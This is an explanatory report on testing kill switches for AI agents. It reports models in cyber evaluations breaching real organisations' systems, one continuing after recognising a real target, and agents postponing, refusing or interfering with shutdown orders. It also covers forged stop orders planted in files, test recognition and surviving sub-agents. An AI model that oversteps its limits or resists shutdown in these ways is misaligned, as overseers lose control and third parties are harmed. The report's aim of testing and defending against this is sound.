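Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and neither company knew. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six runs. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until 24 July, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 past runs. It began the review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

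Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports. Irregular informed the affected AI developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It said it had not needed to announce them because the model stopped in each case, so its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is a weak defence of the test itself, because the isolation had failed and testers can't count on a model's behaviour to limit the damage. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model continued after recognising that the system was real.

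Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 model got internet access because of a misconfiguration by Irregular. CTech says the model "escaped" its test environment, while Irregular told Semafor that there was no "sandbox escape". The distinction matters because, by checking the settings, testers can find a connection that someone left open. That check would not have found the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face in July.

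Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who read 299 randomly chosen transcripts would have had less than a 3% chance of finding one. Automated monitoring was also difficult because the usual tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. But trying once to open an outside website from a test machine could have shown that the connection was live.

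Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a different problem because it had deliberately connected its test to the internet. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the full ability of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert. An error in some of the task instructions made the task appear impossible by permitted means. This error can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because agents also exceeded their task in some runs with correct instructions.

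The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but detection had taken about three days. Ending a run also did not end all its effects, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI then had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

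The organisations have since changed how they test. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and says it will monitor runs continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, expanded its manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and was resuming most of its work.

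Some security specialists were surprised that the AI companies were not better prepared. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports a similar accident in 2019, described by Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai. He said a misconfigured firewall let his team's prototype agent leave a founder's home network and scan other systems.

### Precautions for the test itself

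The first precaution is a written scope. Security testers normally list the targets, off-limits systems, credentials, stopping conditions, and what to do if they find live customer data, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The agents need to know the scope too. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where its models could look, and the company thinks clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept them off the internet. But a written instruction works only if the agent complies, so the network has to enforce the same limits.

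SC Media also warns that the test environment can be wrong even when the scope is correct, as happened at Irregular. Testers should therefore check the environment before any agent starts. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. These include blocking all outgoing connections except those on a strict list and sending permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Testers can check the block by trying to reach an unlisted site from every machine in the test, and should repeat this after any change to the setup.

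Someone also has to watch the traffic during the test, since an agent may find a way out that the check missed. The agencies suggest planting canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use. If an agent uses one, the tester knows it has gone out of bounds.

These limits reduce realism less in a kill-switch test than in a hacking test. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential to its work because real attackers use the internet. A kill-switch test measures whether agents stop, so the agents need access only to the services they normally use in their work.

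The agents in the test should have the same kinds of permissions as live agents, but wherever possible their credentials should work only on dummy accounts. The refund company could set up fake customers at its real payment service and link them to bank accounts the company owns. A local imitation of the service would be safer, but it wouldn't show how quickly the real one rejects a revoked credential.

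Invented website names also need care, because someone may already have registered them. Internet standards reserve the ending ".test", so nobody can register a public website under it, but an agent might recognise such an address as part of a test. The company can instead register a realistic address and keep control of it. Irregular recommends checking names again before each run, because people constantly register new ones.

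Testers must assume that the switch under test will fail, so they need a second way to stop the agents that doesn't depend on the same sign-in service, network or staff. The refund company could arrange for its payment provider to freeze outgoing refunds on request. It could also plant the fault in only four of the 200 agents and pay their refunds from a separate account holding $5,000. At $160 a minute, the money would last 31 minutes, longer than the 26 minutes the pass mark allows. Staff would still have to halt the whole fleet, but the planted refunds could cost at most $5,000.

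The company should trigger the second stop on its own before the drill, because Google's engineers didn't discover that their undo procedure was faulty until they needed it. If the tester has to use the second stop during the drill, the kill switch has failed the test, even if no customer loses anything.

The plan should also list the events that will end the test early. For the refund company, these could include a planted refund reaching a real customer, an agent contacting an unlisted address, a delivery agent stopping, or a real emergency starting elsewhere. A monitoring failure should also be on the list, and the US agencies recommend having a shutdown policy for that case. One named person who is not responding to the drill should watch for these events and have the authority to end the test without asking anyone. In an unannounced drill, this person also needs an agreed phrase to tell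 staff whether an alarm is part of the exercise. Otherwise, staff might report a planted fault to the police or dismiss a real emergency as part of the drill.

After each run, testers should delete the machines and accounts it used, so that nothing left over affects the next run. The US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Testers should also keep a record of the exact setup and everything the agents did, in case somebody finds a mistake months later. Anthropic still had its transcripts, so it could search them and report that six runs were affected. Irregular's August account of its accidents gave no total, and critics accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

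## Testing whether the agent stops when told

A stop request is the least disruptive way to halt an agent, because an agent that complies can finish a record or close a file first. It's also the only part of a kill switch that depends on the agent's compliance. Perez points out that an instruction, however firm, is just one of the influences on what a model does. A company therefore needs to know how often its agents comply. It can measure this without involving a live system, because the test only requires the agent's reply.

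### Turning recorded work into a test

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build stop tests from work that agents have already done. The tester starts with a recorded trajectory, a log of the task's original instructions, every reply the agent gave and every result its tools returned. The tester cuts the log at a chosen point, such as halfway through the messages, and adds a stop request there. The model under test receives the shortened log as if it had done the work itself, though the recording can come from a different model. Software then scores what the model does next.

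The model can answer with one of four commands: stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's signature. Its instructions include a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the trusted operator's key. If the model asks for a check, software outside its control compares the signature with that key and reports the result. The check is optional, even before stopping.

A signature on the stop order makes the test results easier to interpret. Attackers often hide instructions in web pages and files that agents read, which is called prompt injection, and a careful agent should ignore those instructions. An agent that disregards an unexpected stop order may therefore be resisting its operator or protecting itself from a forgery. If the agent has no way to verify the order, the tester can't tell which.

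Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks done by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Each task had six versions of the stop request: a plain order, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten cutting points for each, the design had 7 × 150 × 6 × 10 = 63,000 trials.

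### How often the agents carried on

The agents usually stopped when told. Across all seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 1.1% on all three.

These figures include only trials in which the agent postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. They leave out replies that neither confirmed a stop nor continued the work, such as empty or garbled ones. A kill-switch tester should count those as failures too, because the agent has not confirmed that it is stopping. On that stricter count, agents failed to register a stop in 3.2% of trials on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat. Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was zero, but it registered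 a stop in only 93.9% of trials.

Even a small failure rate matters in a large fleet. If each of the refund company's 200 agents failed to stop 3.2% of the time, about six would carry on after each order, on average. If they failed independently, all 200 would stop only about once in 670 attempts. For a 95% chance that all of them stop, each would have to comply about 99.97% of the time, and by the sample-size rule, showing this would take nearly 12,000 trials without a failure. Agents that run the same model and receive the same message will probably fail together more often than independent agents would. This makes it more likely that every agent stops, but also that many fail at once.

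The wording of the order had a large effect on some models. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-incident requests but only 2.3% of the cancellations. On SWE-chat, it failed most often on the plain order to stop, at 18.2%. Cancellations had the lowest overall failure rate in all three collections, perhaps because a cancelled task leaves the agent nothing to finish. The six requests differ in several ways, so the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

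Some of the failures were mistakes in using the commands. In nearly half of the non-compliant replies to the plain order on SWE-chat, the agent accepted the order in words but then issued the command to postpone. It may have meant to stop, but a harness acts on the command and would have let it continue.

The timing of the stop request also mattered, but its effect varied between datasets. On SWE-bench, overall non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, and more of the late replies said the work was almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it called fewer late requests suspicious. SWE-chat showed no clear trend. A test that always interrupts agents at the same moment could therefore miss a model's worst behaviour, and the worst moment differs between models.

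Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons agents gave for continuing. On SWE-bench, 52% of the non-compliant replies gave no reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason (39%) was that the request looked suspicious, but few of those agents had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common reason (26%) was that the task came first. Some agents took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." These are the agents' own explanations, which may not be the real causes.

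Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

Agents were still more likely to comply with requests they had verified. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 1.8% of the requests it had verified and 28.7% of those it had not. The check may not have caused this difference, because the agents chose whether to use it, and an agent already inclined to stop may also be more inclined to check.

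A company can act on some of these findings with little effort. Its stop order should say what happens to unfinished work, since several agents kept working to save or submit theirs. The test should use the exact text that on-call staff will send.

The company should also test the exact model it uses. In a smaller experiment with the plain order and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop on 44% of 50 tasks, while its Opus 5 stopped every time. These rates are rough because each model ran only 50 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 8% of the time in that experiment and 18% in another 50 runs with the same order and the same collection of tasks.

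### Ignored orders and forged orders

Biyani and colleagues also sent the six requests as plain text, with no signature or other way to check the sender. Each model gave about 300 replies on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's published non-compliance rate rose from 11.7% with the signature check to 47.5% without it, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23.0%.

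The published figures exaggerate the change because unclear replies count as failures only in the runs without signatures. The middle columns below correct for this by counting every reply without a registered stop. The last column shows how many forged orders each model obeyed.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | No stop, with signature check | No stop, without check | Forged orders obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
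| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models still did worse without the signature check. DeepSeek did much better without it, possibly because the version with signatures requires replies in an exact format and DeepSeek often failed to give a clear reply. A complicated stop procedure can itself cause failures.

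To test forged orders, Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that the agents read during their tasks. An agent should treat such text as data and keep working. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that can't check who sent an order either obey forged halts or ignore real ones.

Gemini and Qwen fit that description, but the trade-off looks weaker when genuine and forged orders use the same wording. All the forged orders used the overseer's message, which the models obeyed unusually well when it was genuine. Without signatures, Fable 5 disobeyed 4% of the genuine overseer orders on Terminal-Bench and obeyed one of the 32 forgeries. DeepSeek and Kimi each obeyed every genuine order and five forgeries. These models could often distinguish a genuine order from the same words in a file.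 The samples are small, though. Qwen obeyed none of its 32 forgeries, and even that result shows only that it probably obeys fewer than about 9% of such forgeries.

A stop test must therefore measure both how often agents ignore genuine orders and how often they obey forged ones. A model that halts whenever it sees the word "stop" would score perfectly on the first measure but would also obey forged orders. When agents process refunds, for example, a customer could type a stop order into the box for the refund reason. The company can test for this by sending an order through its real channel and then planting the same text in dummy refund claims.

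A signature check protects against forged stop orders only if something enforces it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the trials with signatures but checked the signature in only 6.9%. An agent that stops without checking would probably stop for a forged order too. Biyani and colleagues planted forgeries only in the runs without signatures, so they did not measure how much the check helps.

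The harness could verify each signed stop order itself and restart any agent that stops without a valid one. The switch would then also depend on the signing key, which can expire or go missing, so drills need to cover the key too.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It might comply because it expects to be scored on obedience, or ignore an order because it believes nothing in a simulation matters. The measured compliance rate could therefore be too high or too low.

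Many models can recognise tests quite well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results don't show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or act on it.

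One response is to build tests from real work. In 2026, Igor Ivanov and David Demitri Africa published LURE ("live-usage replay evaluations"), a method that replays realistic agent sessions and adds the test question at the end. ShutdownMod does the same with stop requests, and Biyani and colleagues used LURE's questions to measure how much the resulting transcripts looked like tests. Two other models read each transcript and estimated the probability that it came from a test. The models answered five versions of the question, and the researchers averaged the scores.

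The sessions in SWE-chat looked much more natural than the benchmark tasks:

| Collection | Average score before the stop request | Average score with the request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The SWE-chat tests' score of 0.788 seems high because these judges give high scores to almost everything. In a separate collection where it was known which examples were tests, they gave genuine use an average of 0.807 and tests 0.966, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to the judges as ordinary use. The stop request and the reply added 0.358, nearly half of the SWE-chat tests' score. These tests looked more natural when the request came late in a session, perhaps because the judges had seen more real work by then.

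The judges were not the agents under test, so the scores do not measure what those agents recognised. The comparison between collections may also depend partly on which model wrote the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that every judge they used rated transcripts by one Claude model as more like real use than those by other models. The developers in SWE-chat were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so its usual writing style may account for some of the lower scores.

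Models can also identify a test from an unusual task, even in realistic surroundings. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a close imitation of Claude Code and gave it ordinary coding tasks drawn from AISI's own use. When they asked models to tell these runs from the real ones, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But the models could pick out tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The surroundings in those tests were equally convincing, so the models must have recognized them from the task itself.

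An agent that hardly ever receives a stop order may suspect that the order is a test. Souly and colleagues note that a suspicious task does less damage to a test if the same task also occurs in real use, because the model will be equally suspicious there. A company can arrange this by regularly stopping live agents for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance, with the same message it would use in an emergency, so that the order no longer indicates a test. The company should also compare how often agents comply with these routine stops and how often they comply in tests. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the test results.

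### Reaching the agent and persuading it

A stop request can fail because the agent never receives it or because the agent reads it and carries on. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, call these delivery and compliance. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, tests whether a website's owner can halt someone else's harmful agent by putting a stop message on a page. The owner can't access the agent's harness, credentials or servers, so the message is the only way they can try to stop it.

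KILLBENCH measures only whether agents obey a stop message. It puts the message on the second page each agent visits and makes sure the agent's software passes it on. The researchers gave agents 550 harmful tasks and compared four kinds of message. They excluded agents that refused the task before reading the message and counted how many of the rest stopped immediately.

The best message, which an automated search had found, halted 47.1% of the agents on average, compared with 46.3% for a handwritten command, 22.6% for a legal notice and 3.7% for the fourth message. The results varied widely by agent. The best message halted 98.1% of agents that ran on Grok 4.3 and could see images, but only 16.4% of agents whose owners had told them to ignore such signals. A malicious owner would presumably give that instruction, so 16.4% is probably the more useful figure for a website under attack.

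Lee and colleagues also tested the messages on harmless GPT-5.2 agents, which normally completed 78.7% of their tasks. With the best message on the page they completed 22.0%, with the legal notice 1.6%, and with the handwritten command 0.8%. With the fourth message they completed 48.4%, but that message rarely stopped harmful agents. The handwritten command would have ranked near the top in a test that measured only harmful agents, even though it kept harmless agents from completing almost all of their tasks.

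These percentages come from single runs, and they are upper limits because real agents may never load the page that carries the message. The chance that an agent stops is the chance that it receives the message multiplied by the chance that it then complies. If a stop request reached 180 of the 200 refund agents and 96.8% of those complied, about 174 would stop and 26 would carry on. Twenty of those 26 would never have received the request, so fixing delivery would help more than finding a model that complies more often. The test log should record both whether each agent received the request and what it did next.

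### Self-preservation or a misread task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers disagree about whether this is an early form of self-preservation or a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that models fail to comply with shutdown instructions because they misunderstand what they should prioritise. The researchers ran a similar experiment in which a shutdown would prevent Gemini 2.5 Pro from completing its assigned maths problems, and they counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they said clearly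 that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time.

Gemini still complied every time when the researchers told it a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied in every run with the clearer instructions. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have made them resist. All three also complied when the shutdown came after they finished the maths, which fits the view that they were trying to complete the task.

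Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Suspecting a test may have made the model less obedient in this case. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment points to a risk of accidents and is weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own, though it does not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

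A reply beneath the post disputes this reading, arguing that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model that resists to finish its maths is following the same reasoning safety researchers have long feared. An explicit instruction can override that reasoning today, but developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find. A defender of the post answers that instructions can also limit a goal that they set, but might not limit a lasting goal acquired in training. Settling this would take experiments on models with such a lasting goal, and the maths experiment included none.

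Thorstad (2026) gives four reasons for caution in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Schlatter and colleagues used only one kind of task, and resisting shutdown in that task would have harmed nobody. Most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the 13 models, Grok 4. Google DeepMind's clearer wording removed the resistance in the models it tested.

Thorstad asks whether the evidence shows that future systems would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe for humanity. Kill-switch tests can be justified by much weaker evidence. He expects few sceptics to deny that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones will unless developers intervene, and such resistance is enough reason to test for it.

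The instructions are also less dependable than Google DeepMind's perfect scores suggest. A thousand runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3%, in one setting and with one wording. Schlatter and colleagues report that one model interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's message. Companies usually put permanent rules there, so testers should put the instruction wherever the live system has it.

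ShutdownMod gives some support to both sides. Many agents said they carried on because of their task, which is consistent with a misunderstanding. But some carried on after receiving an explicit order and confirming it was genuine, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not include self-preservation among the reasons they looked for, so any replies that mentioned it would probably have gone into a leftover group, which made up 5% to 12% of the classified failures in each collection.

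The tester has to plan for non-compliance whichever side is right. The wrongful refunds cost the same whether the agent keeps issuing them because it wants to survive or because it thinks its manager would want the queue cleared. A misunderstanding may be more likely in a real emergency than in a test, since someone writes the order in a hurry and the agent is busy with a task its designers didn't foresee. The cause does affect the repair, because clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding but are a poor defence against a model with aims of its own.

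Because the company controls the harness, it can back up every stop request with an enforced stop that works whatever the model writes.

### What a reply can't prove

ShutdownMod blocked or merely recorded the commands that agents issued after the stop request. This made the test safe, but the results show only what agents tried to do, not what would have happened if those commands had run. Most agents could reply only once, or twice if they checked the signature. An agent that needed ten seconds to save a file could therefore get the same score as one that would have kept working all night. The test can't measure how long an agent takes to stop, so the company has to measure that in a drill.

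All three collections consist of software work. An agent that pays refunds, answers customers or runs laboratory equipment may respond differently. The refund company should build its own version from its agents' logs, with customers' details removed, and count separate sessions rather than replies as evidence. ShutdownMod collected up to 3,000 replies from each model in each collection, but they came from only 50 tasks, so Fable 5's zero on Terminal-Bench is weaker evidence than 3,000 independent successes would be.

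In ShutdownMod's tests, the shutdown request always arrived, so they couldn't detect an agent that prevents people from sending one. For example, an agent that persuaded its operator that everything was fine would count as fully compliant. The tests also gave agents only the goals in their instructions, and an agent with a harmful goal left over from training might resist shutdown more.

No trial showed that a process had ended, either. A registered stop is text the model produced, and an agent can return the correct command while a script it started an hour earlier is still paying refunds.

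## Testing the stop that does not depend on the agent

An enforced stop can halt only what the company knows about and can reach. It usually fails for mundane reasons, such as a process missing from a list or a token that stays valid for another hour. The person who ordered the stop often can't see these failures on their screen, so the tester has to go through the system one layer at a time and check each result from outside.

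### The procedure

The tester begins by listing everything the agents can use or have started: processes, sub-agents, credentials, queued work and outside services. For each item, the tester should record how to halt it, how to check from outside that it has halted, and how long it could last if nobody halted it.

The company's own records aren't enough for this. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper on emergency shutdowns, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) warn that revoking credentials may fail if the agent holds credentials that no human knows about. The refund company should therefore also ask its payment service which credentials have moved money in the past month, and its cloud provider which machines the company is being billed for. If a credential or machine appears in only one set of records, the tester should find out why before going further.

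The next step is to fire the stop at each layer separately, with the fleet equally busy each time. If all the layers fire together, a working one hides a broken one. Suppose three layers fail independently, each once in ten attempts, and any one of them is enough to end the refunds. Firing all three together then succeeds 999 times in 1,000, and the tester learns almost nothing about each layer's weaknesses.

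| Layer | What the tester does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Ends every refund agent's session | Whether scripts or sub-agents are still running on any server |
| Credentials | Revokes them while the agents keep working | Whether the payment service refuses each one, and when |
| Network | Cuts the agents' connections | Whether requests still arrive by another route, and whether staff can still reach the halt console |
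| Processes and servers | Ends the processes, then shuts down the machines | Whether anything starts again |
| Payment service | Asks the provider to freeze refunds | What happens to refunds the provider has already accepted |

Then the tester triggers all the layers in a single test, in the order the emergency plan gives, because one layer can interfere with another. For example, cutting the network first may prevent the halt command from arriving.

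During each trial, the tester should watch the systems that the agents affect. A simple script can do this. When Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer, used a script to send the model a short message about once a minute. His request just before 9:58pm Eastern time succeeded, and the next one, a minute later, failed. This timed the stop for his account to within about a minute, without access to anything inside Anthropic.

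Testers can't always observe directly whether a revocation worked. Microsoft's sign-in service notifies other services of revoked access through a private channel. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that its testers couldn't observe this channel, so they had to infer what had happened from the tokens' contents and how services responded to them.

The refund company can set up a similar probe that uses an agent's credential to request a dummy account's balance from the payment service every minute. The probe should run on a machine outside the agents' network, or a network cut will look like a successful revocation. It should also record the reason for each refusal. Willison could rule out a fault in his own connection because his error message showed that the model was unavailable.

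The tester then waits for the length of the longest credential lifetime, which is why the refund company's pass mark includes 30 hours of monitoring. The probe must use a token issued just before the halt, because an older one may expire during the test and lead the tester to conclude wrongly that the revocation worked. The company doesn't have to suspend refunds for the full 30 hours, because it can restart the agents on new credentials and keep watching for any use of the old ones.

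The restart needs supervision too. Staff should first compare the unfinished refunds with the payment service's ledger. The manager can then start a few agents, watch them finish some work, and add the rest in stages. Anthropic also restored its models gradually. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained access to the more restricted Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to general users on 1 July.

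### Sub-agents and scripts that outlive their parent

When one program starts another, the operating system treats them as separate, so ending the first doesn't end the second unless the stop covers both. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes four test programs that an agent had launched. They ran for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using nearly all of a processor core. None appeared in Cursor's terminal panel, and the user found them by listing the machine's processes.

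Sub-agents can survive in the same way. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* describes sub-agents of Anthropic's Claude Code that kept running after the main session crashed, timed out or ended normally. The page briefly summarizes someone else's bug report, so it's weak evidence of how often this happens. Other sessions keep running by design. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code's agent view, a screen for managing several sessions, that a session they dispatch there continues after they close the view.

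Processor use or network traffic on a machine that should be idle is the usual sign that something the agent launched is still running. On a single machine, operators can start each agent and everything it launches as one group, then end the whole group. For sub-agents on other machines, one option is a lease, a permission that expires unless the parent agent renews it every minute or so. Once the parent stops, its sub-agents soon lose their permission, even if nobody knew they existed. The services they use have to check the lease, because if a sub-agent checks its own, stopping it depends on its cooperation.

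### Orchestrators that restart what somebody killed

Large services run under an orchestrator, software that spreads programs across many machines and replaces any that fail. Kubernetes is a widely used one. An administrator sets how many copies of a program to run, and the orchestrator maintains that number. It replaces copies that were deliberately killed as well as those that crashed, so if staff end 200 agents without changing the number, it will start 200 more.

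A bug record from Red Hat, which sells software based on Kubernetes, describes a copy of a program that was stuck on a machine that had stopped responding. The orchestrator had already started a replacement elsewhere, which is what the owner would want if the program were a website.

If a drill leaves a fleet of the expected size in which every agent is only a few minutes old, the system has replaced the agents that were stopped. Staff can prevent this by setting the target number of copies to zero before they end any processes. They also need to switch off schedulers, automatic scaling and any trigger that starts an agent when new work arrives. The tester should then watch for at least a full day, since many schedules run daily. The tester should also repeat the halt while a replacement is still starting, because a stop sent at that moment may reach the old copy and miss the new one.

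### Tokens that work after revocation

Many services give a program two credentials. The program sends an access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. Microsoft says its sign-in service checks whether the user is still authorised each time the program asks for a new token. Revocation therefore blocks the next access token, but the current one may still work.

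Microsoft's faster revocation system, described in *Continuous access evaluation*, is meant to close that gap. But many agents sign in as applications, and the protection for users may not extend to them. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev tested both. Blocking the user eventually invalidated the user's token. Deleting the application's identity had no effect, and he could still make requests with its token up to 24 hours after Microsoft had issued it, contrary to the documentation. Michev first guessed that the protection for applications needed a different licence.

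Microsoft has since extended the faster system. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses a Microsoft post of 26 August about instant revocation for application identities. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) says a disabled or deleted application can now lose access in minutes, where an ordinary token would have lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The feature works only for applications that belong to a single organisation and declare support for it. It covers only Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business data, so it would not revoke a refund agent's token at an outside payment service.

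The probe detects this failure because the service keeps answering after the revocation. The best remedy is for the service to check each payment against a current list of revoked credentials. If the provider won't do that, the company can ask for tokens that last only five minutes. A revoked agent would then lose access sooner, but there would be more false stops, because each agent would have to renew its token 12 times an hour and a sign-in outage of more than five minutes would halt the whole fleet.

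### Queued and half-finished work

By default, Kubernetes gives a program 30 seconds to finish before ending it, according to *Pod Lifecycle*, a copy of its documentation. Suppose a refund takes 40 seconds. The payment service may send the money at second 25, and the halt may end the agent before it records the payment. The queue that assigned the refund receives no confirmation that it is complete, so it eventually assigns the same refund to another agent, which pays it again.

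The damage may appear only after the restart, when customers are paid twice. Before then, it shows up as a mismatch between the payment service's ledger and the company's own records. Staff can reduce the mismatch by pausing the queue before they halt the agents. A stronger protection is to give every refund a unique reference number and have the payment service reject any number it has already paid. A tester can check this by halting an agent after it makes a payment but before it records it, then restarting the agent and counting the payments.

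With reference numbers in place, the company can choose a short grace period, because an interrupted refund won't reach the customer twice.

### A stop that needs the network it is cutting

*Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (gangmuk, 2025) describes an administrator who tried to delete a program serving a Llama language model on a machine that Kubernetes, the orchestrator, could no longer reach. The command printed "deleted" and then hung because Kubernetes was waiting for the unreachable machine to confirm that the program had ended, which it could not do.

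Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* says a machine cut off in this way completes the deletion when the connection returns. Until then, the program may still be running. If only the link to the orchestrator is broken, the company would have lost contact with an agent that could still reach the payment service.

A halt console that needs the company's ordinary login has the same weakness, and an attacker or a capable agent could break the login deliberately. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system might compromise the computers that would carry out a shutdown order.

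The backup route could be a separate management network, with an emergency account that doesn't use the ordinary login, or a timer on each server that shuts down the agents after, say, two minutes without a signal from the control system. The timer works even when the network is down, but any network fault longer than that will also stop the fleet. A drill should include the backup route, because otherwise the emergency account's password could expire unnoticed.

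### A panel that reports success too early

Many control panels turn green when the system accepts a stop order, which may be well before anything has stopped. The Kubernetes documentation warns of an extreme case, where a forced deletion frees the program's name immediately, whether or not the program has ended. In Red Hat's record, when the administrator forced the deletion of the stuck program, a warning appeared that it might continue to run "indefinitely", and the next list of programs no longer showed it. The record concerns an early version of the software, but the current documentation describes the same behaviour.

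Even a forced kill can fail. Platform9's *Container keeps running on node after Kubernetes pod deletion*, a support note from a cloud software company, describes a program that kept running after the cluster had deleted it, even though the logs showed an attempt to end it by force. A program marked "Failed" may also still be running. Kubernetes gives that label to programs on a machine that loses contact, according to *Pod Lifecycle*, but losing contact doesn't end them.

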